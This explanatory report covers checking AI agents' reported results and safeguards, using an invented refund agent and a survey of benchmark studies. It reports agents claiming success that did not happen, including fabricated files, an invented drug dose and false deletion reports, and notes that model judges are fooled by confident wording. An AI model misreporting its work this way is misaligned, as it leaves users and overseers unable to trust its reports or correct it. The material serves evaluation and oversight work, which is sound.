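# Independent confirmation of AI agents' results and safeguards: what counts as evidence and how to check it

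## What an agent claims and what would confirm it

Independent confirmation of an AI agent's work means using evidence the agent does not control to check what it reports and whether the safeguards around it function. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, with limited supervision. Besides producing text for a person to read, as a chatbot does, an agent can send a payment, edit a database or cancel an order. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats these direct effects on other systems as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI.

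Agents normally finish a job with a short written report, which may be enough for a low-stakes task. But the same model did the work and wrote the report, so a misunderstanding that spoiled the work can also make the report wrong. An agent that misreads an error message as a confirmation will report a success, and nothing will look wrong. Reporting a task as completed when the state of the system shows otherwise is called false success, and researchers have begun to measure how often it happens.

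### An invented refund agent

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle 10,000 customer refunds a month. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether a refund is due, and, if so, instructs the shop's payment company to send the money back. The shop's one firm rule is that a person must approve any refund above $500. This set-up is fairly ordinary. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval in customer service among the workflows that suit an agent, and recommends that a person oversee certain actions, including large refunds, until the agent has proved reliable.

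The shop's managers rely on claims, which are any statements that someone asks them to act on. The agent's report "Refund of $686 paid" is a claim about an output. The managers also believe that no refund above $500 goes out unapproved. That is a claim about a safeguard, which is a control that should prevent, block or flag a harmful or unauthorised action.

To test either claim, the shop needs a checker, which can be a person, a program or another model. The checker should usually look at the system of record, which is the database, ledger or device whose state settles whether something happened. This can provide independent confirmation, meaning evidence from a source that the agent does not control and that is unlikely to share the agent's mistakes. The checker confirms very little by reading the agent's message and finding it plausible.

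### One refund, four records

Suppose the agent issues the $686 refund on 2 March to a customer who paid by bank debit, from an account she closed in February. *Refund and cancel payments*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, explains that a refund can only go back to the original payment method, and that the bank may return the money if the customer has closed it. On 20 March somebody at the shop asks whether the customer got her $686, and there are four places to check.

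| Source | Entry for this refund | Did she get the money? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's message, 2 March | "Refund of $686 paid" | Yes |
| Agent's tool log, 2 March | Request to refund 68600 cents; reply: pending | Not yet |
| Payments ledger, read on 20 March | $686 out on 2 March, $686 back on 18 March; status: failed | It left, then came back |
| Customer's bank, asked on 20 March | No credit; account closed | No |

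An agent's message shows only that the agent wrote it. It is useful for knowing what to check, but for little else. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states that an agent's report is not an independent observation, and that the verifying observation should come from the system that owns the state.

The tool log records the calls that the agent's software made and the replies it received. If nobody has tampered with it, the log shows what the agent asked for and what the payment company first replied, which can expose mistakes that the agent's message hides. For example, Stripe takes refund amounts in cents, so an agent that passed 686 instead of 68600 would refund $6.86, and its message could still read "$686". The log doesn't show what happened afterwards. According to Stripe's *The Refund object*, a refund's status can be pending, requires action, succeeded, failed or canceled,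 and a log entry from 2 March shows only the status on that date. In this case, the agent did request the refund, but the payment never arrived. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in programming work, where the agent takes a real action but its report claims a broader outcome.

The ledger is the system of record for the shop's own money, so it establishes whether $686 left the shop's balance and whether it came back. The result depends on when the ledger is read. On 3 March it would have shown $686 going out, and a checker that looked that day would have confirmed the refund, but Stripe allows up to 30 days for a failed refund to return. Stripe's *Understanding refund statuses* explains that "Refunded" means the company has initiated the refund and doesn't guarantee that the money has arrived. For payment methods where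 Stripe first has to collect the customer's bank details, even "succeeded" means only that Stripe expects the money to arrive, and the status changes again if the bank sends the money back.

Only the customer's bank can settle whether she has the money, and it is the source the agent is least able to influence, but the shop cannot read her account. The shop can ask her, or give her a reference number that her bank can trace. Stripe says the usual reference for card refunds can take up to seven business days to become available. If the refund comes soon after the purchase, the payment company may reverse the original charge, which then disappears from her statement without a separate credit appearing. A checker that looked only for a credit would wrongly report that refund as missing.

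Which record can confirm a claim depends on the claim's wording. The ledger is sufficient evidence that a refund was "paid" if the word means that the money left the shop, but good but incomplete evidence if it means that the customer has the money. Most shops with 10,000 refunds a month would probably do no more than check the ledger again after the return period and ask customers only about disputed cases.

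### Why a safeguard is harder to confirm

None of the four records shows whether a person approved the $686. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) recommends that evaluations of agents distinguish four outcomes: attempted, technically completed, policy-compliant and externally verified. The agent attempted this refund and did not complete it. Checking whether it complied with the shop's policy requires a different record, the log of approvals. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises companies in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* to log each human decision with the time and the reviewer's identity.

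With such a log, a clerk can check the claim that no refund above $500 goes out unapproved. She lists every refund above $500 in the ledger and looks for an approval of each with an earlier timestamp. A single refund without an earlier approval refutes the claim.

Even a full set of matches doesn't show that a safeguard works. For example, the agent's instructions may also tell it to request approval for large refunds, and it may have done so all month while the software that should hold back unapproved refunds had stopped working. The records would then show that the agent complied, but not whether anything would have stopped it if it hadn't. A ledger entry can confirm the $686 refund because that is a single event, but a claim about a safeguard also covers refunds that nobody has requested yet.

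A count of zero violations doesn't by itself show that a safeguard works. Suppose the shop's dashboard shows "Unapproved refunds above $500: 0". The approval rule may be working, or perhaps no customer was owed more than $500 that month, so the rule never applied. The rule may also be broken. For instance, it might store its limit as 50,000 cents, and after a software update the amounts start to arrive in dollars. The $686 refund then reaches the rule as 686, which is below 50,000, and goes through. No error appears, because comparing the two numbers is a valid operation. If the dashboard counts only refunds that the rule has flagged as large, it still shows zero.

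A working safeguard with nothing to catch and a failed safeguard are both silent. Aircraft maintenance engineers have long dealt with this problem. They call a function hidden if the crew would not notice its loss during normal duties. An engine's fire detector is an example, because it is silent both when there is no fire and when it has failed.

Jeon (2026), in *Silent Success*, suggests that a check should have a third result besides pass and violation, "unable to determine", and that this result should count as a failure. If the clerk's comparison runs on a night when the approval log is unavailable, it will find no violations and, without the third result, will pass. Similarly, the month without large refunds should be recorded as one in which the rule was never triggered, which neither supports nor weakens the claim. To learn more, someone has to submit a refund that the rule should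 stop and see whether it does.

Stripe permits several partial refunds against one charge, so an agent could return the $686 as two unapproved refunds of $343 and still truthfully claim that no refund above $500 went out without approval. The managers presumably meant that no customer should receive more than $500 for one order without a person's approval, but a checker can test that only if someone writes it down.

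### What makes a confirmation independent

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, divide reviewer independence into separate questions. They argue that auditors' usual approach, which treats independence as something a reviewer either has or lacks, is too coarse for AI agents.

It matters who controls the check. If the same team runs the refund agent and the check on it, and a failed check makes that team look bad, the team has a reason to be lenient.

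A checker that shares components with the refund agent may miss an error for the same reason the agent did. For example, the checker may be a second agent built on the same model, or a program that reads the ledger through the same faulty connection.

Records can be graded by who could have altered them. A log that the agent can edit is weaker evidence than one that only the payment company can write to.

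A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. Suppose the shop's finance department, which has no stake in the agent's success, builds a checking agent on the same model and has it read the refund agent's own summaries. The department is a fairly good choice to control the checker, but the checker is prone to the same mistakes as the agent and sees only the agent's account. Ghanem and Al-Bander would rate the whole arrangement by its weakest part. That seems right for this case, because a short program that compares the refunds due with the payments ledger would be a much better check and cost less. They also point out that independence does not make a badly designed check useful. For example, a fully independent program that tests only whether each refund has a valid order number cannot show whether the customer was paid.

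### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

Independence concerns where the evidence comes from. How well the checker performs is a separate matter, and describing it requires both the catch rate (the share of real faults it detects) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound items it wrongly flags).

Suppose the shop runs the checker on 100 past refunds, 10 known to be bad and 90 known to be good. The checker flags 8 of the bad refunds, a catch rate of 80%, and 9 of the good ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%.

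The catch rate and the false-alarm rate are each nearly useless alone, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to report both or neither. A checker that flags every refund has a catch rate of 100%, but its false-alarm rate is also 100%. A checker that never flags anything has no false alarms and catches nothing, yet it is still right about 90 refunds out of 100, which might well satisfy someone who checked only overall accuracy. The same two rates apply to safeguards. For the approval rule, a false alarm would be a $40 refund that has to wait for a manager.

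The balance shifts when faults are rare. Suppose only 100 of the month's 10,000 refunds go wrong. At the same two rates, the checker catches 80 of the bad refunds but also flags 990 of the 9,900 good ones. Staff then have 1,070 flags to work through, and only about one in 13 is a real fault. Whether that is tolerable depends on how long each flag takes to investigate and how much a missed fault costs. A shop with two people checking flags might reasonably accept a lower catch rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, since staff who find a dozen false alarms in a row may stop looking carefully.

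The staff will discover the 990 false alarms by doing their work. They won't discover the 20 misses that way, because a refund the checker wrongly passes looks like one it rightly passes. The shop could calculate a catch rate only because it already knew which 10 of its 100 test refunds were bad.

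## How often agents report success that did not happen

Researchers who measure false success have an advantage over the shop because they run agents in a simulated business and know in advance what the database should contain after each task. They can compare that with its actual contents, then read what the agent told the customer.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) did this with 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench. In this benchmark, agents handle customer-service requests for a simulated airline, retailer or telecoms company while another model plays the customer. The agents used eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The final database was correct in 8,146 runs and wrong in 1,730.

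To find the false successes among the failures, Advani used a short program that searched each closing message for phrases that claim completion ("successfully", "has been processed") and phrases that admit failure or hand the customer over ("I cannot", "transferring you to a human"). A message with only the first kind counted as a false success, and one with only the second kind counted as an honest failure. The program found 616 false successes and 753 honest failures. It could not classify the other 361 messages, which contained both kinds of phrase or neither. A person who labelled 200 of the classified failures before seeing the program's answers agreed with it on 91.5% of them.

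| Tasks | Runs | Failures | Failures reported as success | "Done" reports that were false (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 7% |

The study's abstract gives the airline and retail share as 45–48% and its introduction gives 44–52%, but the difference is too small to matter here.

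### From failures to "done" reports

Advani's percentages give the share of failures that the agent reported as successes. A manager at the shop who reads "done" wants to know how likely that report is to be false, which the last column of the table estimates. Across all three businesses, agents falsely reported success in 616 runs and succeeded in 8,146, so about 7% of "done" reports were false, or one in 14. For the retail tasks, which are the closest to the refund agent's work, the estimate is about one in eight. Both estimates assume that the agent also said "done" in every successful run, which Advani did not count.

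The shop can't simply adopt these figures, because they depend on how often the agent fails. Suppose the refund agent fails on 100 of its 10,000 refunds and reports 47 of those failures as paid, matching the retail share. Then fewer than 0.5% of its "paid" messages are false. That rate is much better, but 47 customers are still waiting for money, and the shop can't tell from the messages which customers they are.

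The rate also varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 reported success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview in 79%. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Advani read that reasoning and found mostly arguments that the action should have worked, made without checking the database.

Labels based on an agent's phrasing may be unreliable, so Advani repeated the measurement on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping. At the end of a task, an AppWorld agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database field, which needs no interpretation. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry. They wrote "success" 2,014 times in all, so about 71% of those entries were false.

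Those agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are old models by 2026 standards. Advani also excluded two agent designs that always write "success" when they finish, and every run that ended without an entry. The AppWorld result is good evidence that false success is not an artefact of the phrase search, but we can't infer much from it about how often current agents report false success.

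### Newer models on the same apps

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, eight of them released in 2026, on AppWorld tasks. Each task had an added pressure, such as a notice from a supposed superior, a corrupted file or a limit on the number of queries. A model then compared the agent's reports with the record of what the agent had seen and done.

The share of runs with a misleading report ranged from zero (of 472 runs) for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query limit while cleaning up a mailbox and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

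These are shares of all runs with a clear verdict, so they are not comparable with Advani's shares of failures. The verdicts came from a model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which reached no clear decision on about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's runs. The zero for Claude Opus 5 means that Gemini found nothing misleading in its runs under these conditions. Even so, the models differ so much that an organisation would learn little about its own agent from an industry average.

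### A customer who can see the result

Telecom is the outlier in the table, with false success in only 3% of failures. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the database, but in the telecom tasks the simulated customer can check the state independently. If the agent tells her that her phone now works, she can try it and say that it doesn't, and the agent then has to deal with the failure before the conversation ends.

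This explanation is plausible, but Advani presents it as a hypothesis. The data include only one business of this kind, with 15 false successes, and its tasks, such as fixing a phone setting, also differ in other ways from tasks like cancelling a flight. A proper test would run the same tasks twice, with and without a customer who can see the result.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) provides some indirect support. Programming agents overlooked their own errors in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of their tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed the mistakes. Agents that operate a computer's screen usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks, because the screen gave them much less feedback. Agents faked success most often in open-ended tasks with no automatic check. Like the telecom result, this evidence is weaker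 because it compares different kinds of work.

The equivalent for the refund agent would be to run the comparison with the payments ledger before it replies, and to return any mismatch to the agent. This is probably worth doing even if the hypothesis is wrong.

### Why reading the transcript is a weak check

Many organisations monitor agents with a model judge, a language model asked to decide whether another model did its task. Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 295 tau2-bench transcripts, using several prompts with each.

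The study scores the judges by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and a judge that gets every pair right scores 1.

The highest score for any judge with any prompt was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message. The same judge scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, with a list of the actions the agent should have taken.

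Confident language seems to have misled the judges. They rated transcripts with phrases such as "successfully" as more complete than transcripts in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of what had happened in the database. When Advani compared agents that falsely claimed success with agents that admitted failure, the judges scored the honest agent lower in most pairs. A judge that can query the database or re-run the work has better evidence than these judges had.

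A much simpler program did better. It counts words and two-word phrases in the transcript and learns from labelled examples which ones accompany false success. On tasks not seen in training, it reached an AUROC of 0.83. If staff reviewed the 10% of runs it scored as most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge, but half of the runs they reviewed would be false alarms.

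However, the program relies only on vocabulary. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or vice versa, its AUROC fell to 0.69 or lower. One version recovered to about 0.8 after training on 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business. A shop that can check refunds in its own ledger has little use for such a program, except perhaps to decide which refunds to check first.

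Only the tau2-bench scores measure how well a checker can separate false "done" reports from true ones. The gap is even larger on AppWorld, with 0.54 for the best judge and 0.95 for the best trained program, but those scores are less useful. The judges saw 100 false successes, 100 honest failures and no real successes, so a judge that correctly marked all 200 as failed, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5. The trained program's test runs add up to the same 1,879 failures, so its 0.95 also appears to measure how well it separates misreported failures from admitted ones. The agent's own "success" or "fail" entry already separates them.

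### When the tools are broken

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on 11 models on 200 simple tasks, such as reading a file and answering a question about it. Unlike in tau2-bench, where an agent may or may not run into trouble, every task was set up so that the agent could not do it as asked. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's answer disclosed the problem, as an honest agent's would.

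| What was wrong | Average share of tasks in which the agent did not disclose it |
|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | 62.5% |
| The file lacked the needed information | 76.4% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one lay beside it | 53.6% |
| There was no download tool | 72.1% |
| The document to download did not exist | 60.7% |

In one medical task, an agent searched for a dose of the blood thinner Xarelto, logged "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. When the required document did not exist, agents wrote a fake one and saved it under the requested name in 45% of tasks. Guo and colleagues excluded from this figure any fake that contained a hint of being synthetic.

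These rates apply only when something has blocked the task, so they are a poor guide to how often an agent's reports are false in a normal week. But missing files and broken tools are ordinary events. If the shop's connection to its payment company failed for an afternoon, the refund agent would be blocked on every refund it handled during that time.

When Guo and colleagues told three of the models not to guess and to report anything unusual, non-disclosure fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. Dropping the requirement to answer in a fixed format also reduced it, by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. For example, the refund agent cannot report that the payment system is down on a form that accepts only "paid" or "declined".

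Guo and colleagues (2026) report in conference slides that they added a tool whose only purpose was to report failure. Non-disclosure fell from 92.5% to 25% when the file reader was broken, but only from 52.5% to 45% when a similar file was nearby. The difference could arise because an agent that has found a substitute may not treat the task as a failure.

### Reports from real programming work

The studies so far used invented tasks, whereas *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* draws on real conversations between programmers and coding agents in public software projects. One researcher compared 435 of the agents' reports with the records of their work, and another verified the results. In 162 reports (37.2%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they showed.

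A report counted toward the 37% if even one of its claims was wrong, and the reports averaged nearly six checkable claims each, so the figure doesn't mean that 37% of the jobs failed. Some errors were small. For example, one agent reported 14 items on a to-do list that had 10.

The researchers also classified 339 claims from conversations in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had conceded. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. In one case, a programmer wanted an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposed change awaiting acceptance into a project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the pull request had not changed. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts. Resolving a disputed claim took an average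 of 4.3 more user messages. The collection doesn't include errors that nobody noticed, so subtle errors may be more common than they appear here.

The same researchers built a model judge on GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim in a report against the records, using the kinds of error they had found as a guide. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. Without that guide, GPT-6 Astra caught 60%. The guided judge did far better than Advani's judges, which suggests that his result is not a limit on all judges. It was newer, and programming records contain file contents and test results that customer-service transcripts lack. The human labels came from the same records, though, so both the judge and the researchers would have missed any error that left no trace in them.

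Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents to order, found nine final reports that the record contradicted, all of which claimed completion. It found no such contradictions in the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but a shop with limited staff could reasonably spend most of its checking time on messages that say "paid".

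### Mistakes, fabrications and overstatements

A false report can come about in at least three ways, and each calls for a slightly different check.

An agent may draw the wrong conclusion from real evidence. In the programming study, one agent filtered a code-checking tool's output down to a line showing that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but the line showed only that the check had run. The refund agent would make the same mistake if it read "pending" as "paid". Looking at the original record is usually enough to catch this.

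Fabrication means the agent invents the evidence. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to forward a return label to the user's friend but could not read the attachment. It wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. An agent that reported the problem got a lower score for task completion. A checker that only looked for an attachment with the right name would have passed the fake, so a checker has to trace the file to its source.

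When an agent overstates its success, it exaggerates something it really did, as with the upload to the wrong repository, so a record of the action can mislead the checker. The checker has to look for the result the user asked for.

The agent's intent is harder to establish. The Xarelto log shows that the agent had evidence of its failure before it answered, but not that it planned to deceive. Guo and colleagues define deception as a mismatch between what an agent reports and what happened, and say explicitly that they don't mean a maliciously learned policy. They suspect that training rewards answers that look complete, and that agents treat a tool's error message as a minor glitch. The effect of the fixed answer format fits this explanation, though it doesn't rule out others. Zhang and colleagues likewise judge what the agent reported, without assessing its intent.

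The agent's intent doesn't affect whether a particular customer has her money, but it would matter if the shop's managers wanted to predict whether the agent might also alter the records that could expose it.

### What AI companies have disclosed

In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its coding agent Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have finished "extremely difficult or impossible software engineering tasks", such as modifying code that did not exist (Nolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*). OpenAI warned that users might believe the agent had completed critical steps when it had not.

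Companies can train against the problem, but the improvement may be narrow. Guo and colleagues found that when a document did not exist, GPT-5 always disclosed this. They attribute the result to measures against deception that OpenAI describes in the model's system card, the safety document published with a model. When its file reader was broken, GPT-5 failed to disclose the problem in 62.5% of tasks.

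Nolan also repeats a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a user who asked Anthropic's Claude Code to review 80 files. Claude Code reported that it had reviewed all 80, but it had opened only 11. This is a second-hand account of one case. Responding to complaints that Claude Code had become lazy, Anthropic separately blamed programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. That explanation addresses reduced effort, which doesn't by itself explain why a model would report work it hadn't done.

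OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover misaligned behaviour in general, so the comparison does not show how often either model falsely reported success. OpenAI also cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

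Evidence from outside the companies also points to some improvement. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real programming sessions and found that problems overall became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026. However, inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of those problems. False reports could therefore have become more or less frequent, so the trend does not show whether a "done" message became more trustworthy.

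## Writing the acceptance test before the work starts

Advani could count false successes because tau2-bench comes with an answer key, but the shop has none unless somebody writes one. An acceptance test is a written list of conditions that a result must meet before anyone relies on it. The shop should write it before the agent starts, because afterwards people are tempted to accept whatever the agent produced. For example, a manager who sees $686 leave the account on 2 March may decide that this is what "paid" meant.

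### A test for one refund

Gao (2026) begins *AgentEval* by asking whether a refund agent much like the shop's moved the money exactly once and changed only the order it had authority to change. To answer such questions, the shop splits "refund the customer" into separate requirements and names a fact that somebody can look up for each one. It then lists the side effects that must not occur.

| Requirement | Fact that settles it | Where to look |
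|---|---|---|
| Right amount | Refunds on this order total 68600 cents, the sum due under the returns policy | Payments ledger, order record |
| Right payee | The refund reverses the customer's original charge | Payments ledger |
| Single payment | The order has exactly one refund, not counting failed attempts | Payments ledger |
| Money stayed out | No entry shows the money coming back within 30 days | Payments ledger, read again after 30 days |
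| Approval | A named person approved this order and amount before the agent sent the refund | Approval log |
| Nothing else changed | The agent's login made no other changes during the job | Change logs of the order and payment systems |

The approval line should apply whenever the refunds on one order total more than $500, so that two refunds of $343 can't avoid it.

The last line is the hardest to check in a live business. Researchers using a simulator can compare the whole database before and after the agent's work, but in a shop other customers' orders change every minute, so the checker has to pick out the changes made under the agent's login. That works only if the agent doesn't share a login with the staff.

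Each line can pass, fail or be unknown. Under Gao's rule, the refund passes if every line passes, fails if any line fails, and is otherwise unknown. On 3 March the $686 refund would be unknown, because the 30 days were not over. On 20 March it would fail, because the ledger showed the money coming back.

The shop shouldn't accept a refund whose result is "unknown", which is consistent with Jeon's advice to count "unable to determine" as a failure, but it should respond to "unknown" differently from "fail". Gao removed required fields from copies of the records of 192 simulated retail runs. A basic checker marked all 192 as failures, although the agents had completed the return in 187 of them. A version that checked for missing fields first marked them unknown. If the shop's software responds to "fail" by paying again, an incomplete record could lead it to pay a second $686.

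### Keeping the test out of the agent's reach

The agent has to know the requirements, but it must not be able to edit the test, and it is safer if it can't read the expected answers either. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how agents operate the controls on a web page, keeps the target values in a part of the page's code that the agent doesn't see. *Claw-Eval* (2026) copies its grading scripts and reference answers into the agent's workspace only after the agent has stopped. AgentEval fixes the task and the checker before the run and sends the agent neither the checker nor the answers.

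More simply, the shop can store the test under an account that the agent can't write to, and keep dated versions so that nobody can quietly change a limit halfway through the month. The agent can still receive the results before it replies to a customer, so it can find out that an amount is wrong without being able to change which amount the test accepts.

### What a correct final state leaves open

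Checking that the final ledger is correct covers very little of what makes a refund correct. The agent must also have read the request correctly, had the authority to act on it and used only permitted actions. The payment system must have carried out those actions, and nothing else can have changed.

For example, the agent may have issued a refund correctly when the customer had asked for a replacement. Someone else who had her order number may have sent the message. The agent may have opened other customers' records while looking for hers, which the ledger would not show. Or it may have sent the money at 10:00 and got approval at 10:05.

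The result also depends on how much of the request the test covers. In Gao's 192 retail runs, the agents completed the return 187 times but did everything the customer had asked for only 177 times. In one run, the agent returned a thermostat but failed to change a separate order for a mouse. Without either test being faulty, that run would pass a test of the return and fail a test of the whole request.

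According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), the benchmark MedAgentBench grades a change to a record by the request the agent sent. It never reads the record afterwards to check that the change was made. A checker like that would pass the $686 refund while it was still pending. Zhu and Cai add that even a tool call that matches the expected one doesn't show that the agent had authority to make it.

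The opposite mistake is to treat a refused request as a violation that took effect. In one of Gao's runs, an agent tried to resolve a support ticket under the name "audit", which the rules did not allow. The system refused and nothing changed. The agent then resolved the ticket under the correct name, so the run passed. Gao had to correct the study's second checker because it mishandled refused actions. The shop might reasonably log such attempts separately, since it is useful to know if an agent keeps trying forbidden actions, even if none succeeds.

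*Claw-Eval* combines the record of the agent's steps, the logs of the services that received its requests, and a snapshot of the final state. For the refund, that would cover most of the gaps, but the shop's own identity check would still have to establish whether the person who asked was the customer.

### Right results reached the wrong way

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call a run a corrupt success if the agent reaches the correct final state but breaks a rule on the way. A false success ends in the wrong state, so no run can be both.

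One study tested three models on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. It then applied six more conditions to the runs that the benchmark had scored as successes. The agent had to follow company policy, describe that policy accurately, claim only actions it had taken, report data accurately, respect the customer's stated wishes and answer the customer's questions. Depending on the model and the type of task, between 27% and 78% of the successes broke at least one condition.

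| Model, retail tasks | Success by the benchmark's score | Success with all six conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% |

Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking in one column and loses to it in the other, so a company's choice between them would depend on which test it used.

"Corrupt" is a strong word for some of these runs, because it is applied equally to an agent that cancels a booking against policy and one that leaves a question unanswered. Cao and colleagues list this as a limitation. The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the three models under test. The researchers read all 131 airline cases it flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model, so false alarms were rare. Because they read only flagged cases, their check doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

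*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports an even higher figure for an older model. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect tau2-bench score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. However, in 449 of the 723 recorded violations, an agent sent the customer text and called a tool in the same message, which a customer would hardly notice. In 11 others, an agent skipped the required calculator and did the sums in its reply. This is more worrying because sooner or later a total will be wrong.

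The shop therefore has to decide in advance which missed steps should make a refund fail the test. A refund paid without prior approval should clearly fail. The format of the agent's messages probably isn't important enough to count, and failing refunds over it will make the serious violations harder to find.

An agent can also reach a correct result by using information it should not have used. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, use the term "success provenance" for the question of what information a success depended on. Suppose the refund agent should work out the $686 from the order and the returns policy, but instead copies the number from a customer's message that says "you owe me $686". The ledger is right only because this customer was honest.

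Luo and Peng tested for this kind of dependence with HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The models answered each question with only the normal material, with an added source that contained the correct answer, and with the same source containing a wrong answer of the same type. They scored 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher when the added answer was correct than when it was wrong, so they were not relying only on the normal material.

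The gap combines the help from a correct value with the harm from a wrong one, and the experiment can't separate them. The models were also small and old (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion). Because the researchers planted the answers, the result doesn't show how often agents find answers by themselves. The shop can still use the method in a test environment, by sending a message that demands $786 for an order on which $686 is due and checking which amount the agent pays.

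### Whether the records can support a pass

A well-worded test is useless without the records needed to apply it. In *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, Gao and Zhou (2026) examined runs that five benchmarks had already scored. They checked whether each run's saved records supported the benchmark's claim of success, contradicted it, or were insufficient to decide. The share of supported runs gives a lower bound on the success rate, and adding the undecided runs gives an upper bound.

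| Benchmark | Reported success | Success the records can support | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 61.0% | 15.9–65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo (tasks under attack) | 80.7% | 63.7–80.3% | 16.7% |
| tau3-retail (customer service) | 77.0% | 70.7–71.0% | 0.3% |
| MiniWoB (small web tasks) | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0% |
| AppWorld (personal apps) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0% |

The AndroidWorld score may be about right, but it can't be confirmed because half the runs lacked a record of the phone's state after the task. The tau3-retail records are nearly complete, and the reported score is above the upper bound they allow. That benchmark could accept a run in which a required action had failed. AppWorld's reported score matches its records exactly.

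Before the first refund, the shop should check that every fact its test depends on will be recorded. If the approval log stores only "approved" and not the time, a checker can't tell later whether the approval came before the payment. The shop can easily add a timestamp before work starts, but it can't add one afterwards to approvals already logged.

### When the test itself is wrong

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, follows much of the procedure above. Each problem comes from a real fault in a public software project and has two sets of tests, neither of which the model sees. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The second should pass before and after the fix, to show that the fix broke nothing else. OpenAI chose the 500 problems by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidates.

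The tests still had many errors. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), the tests relied on specific function names that the task had never mentioned in 35.5% of the problems, and checked unrelated features in 18.8%. In the refund example, a similarly flawed test would fail a correct payment because the agent wrote "damaged item" in the notes field instead of "item damaged".

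OpenAI deliberately audited problems that models often failed, where faulty tests are likely to be more common, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, which is still enough to matter at the top of a ranking. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) found in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that neighbouring agents in the top ten differ by less than the tests' errors. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

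*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends testing exactly what the task states. In an audit of 150 failures, the checker had rejected correct work in 16 cases, including five answers that failed a text match. A test can also check too little. If the task specifies a method but the test checks only the outcome, an agent can pass without following the method.

### Deciding how to count

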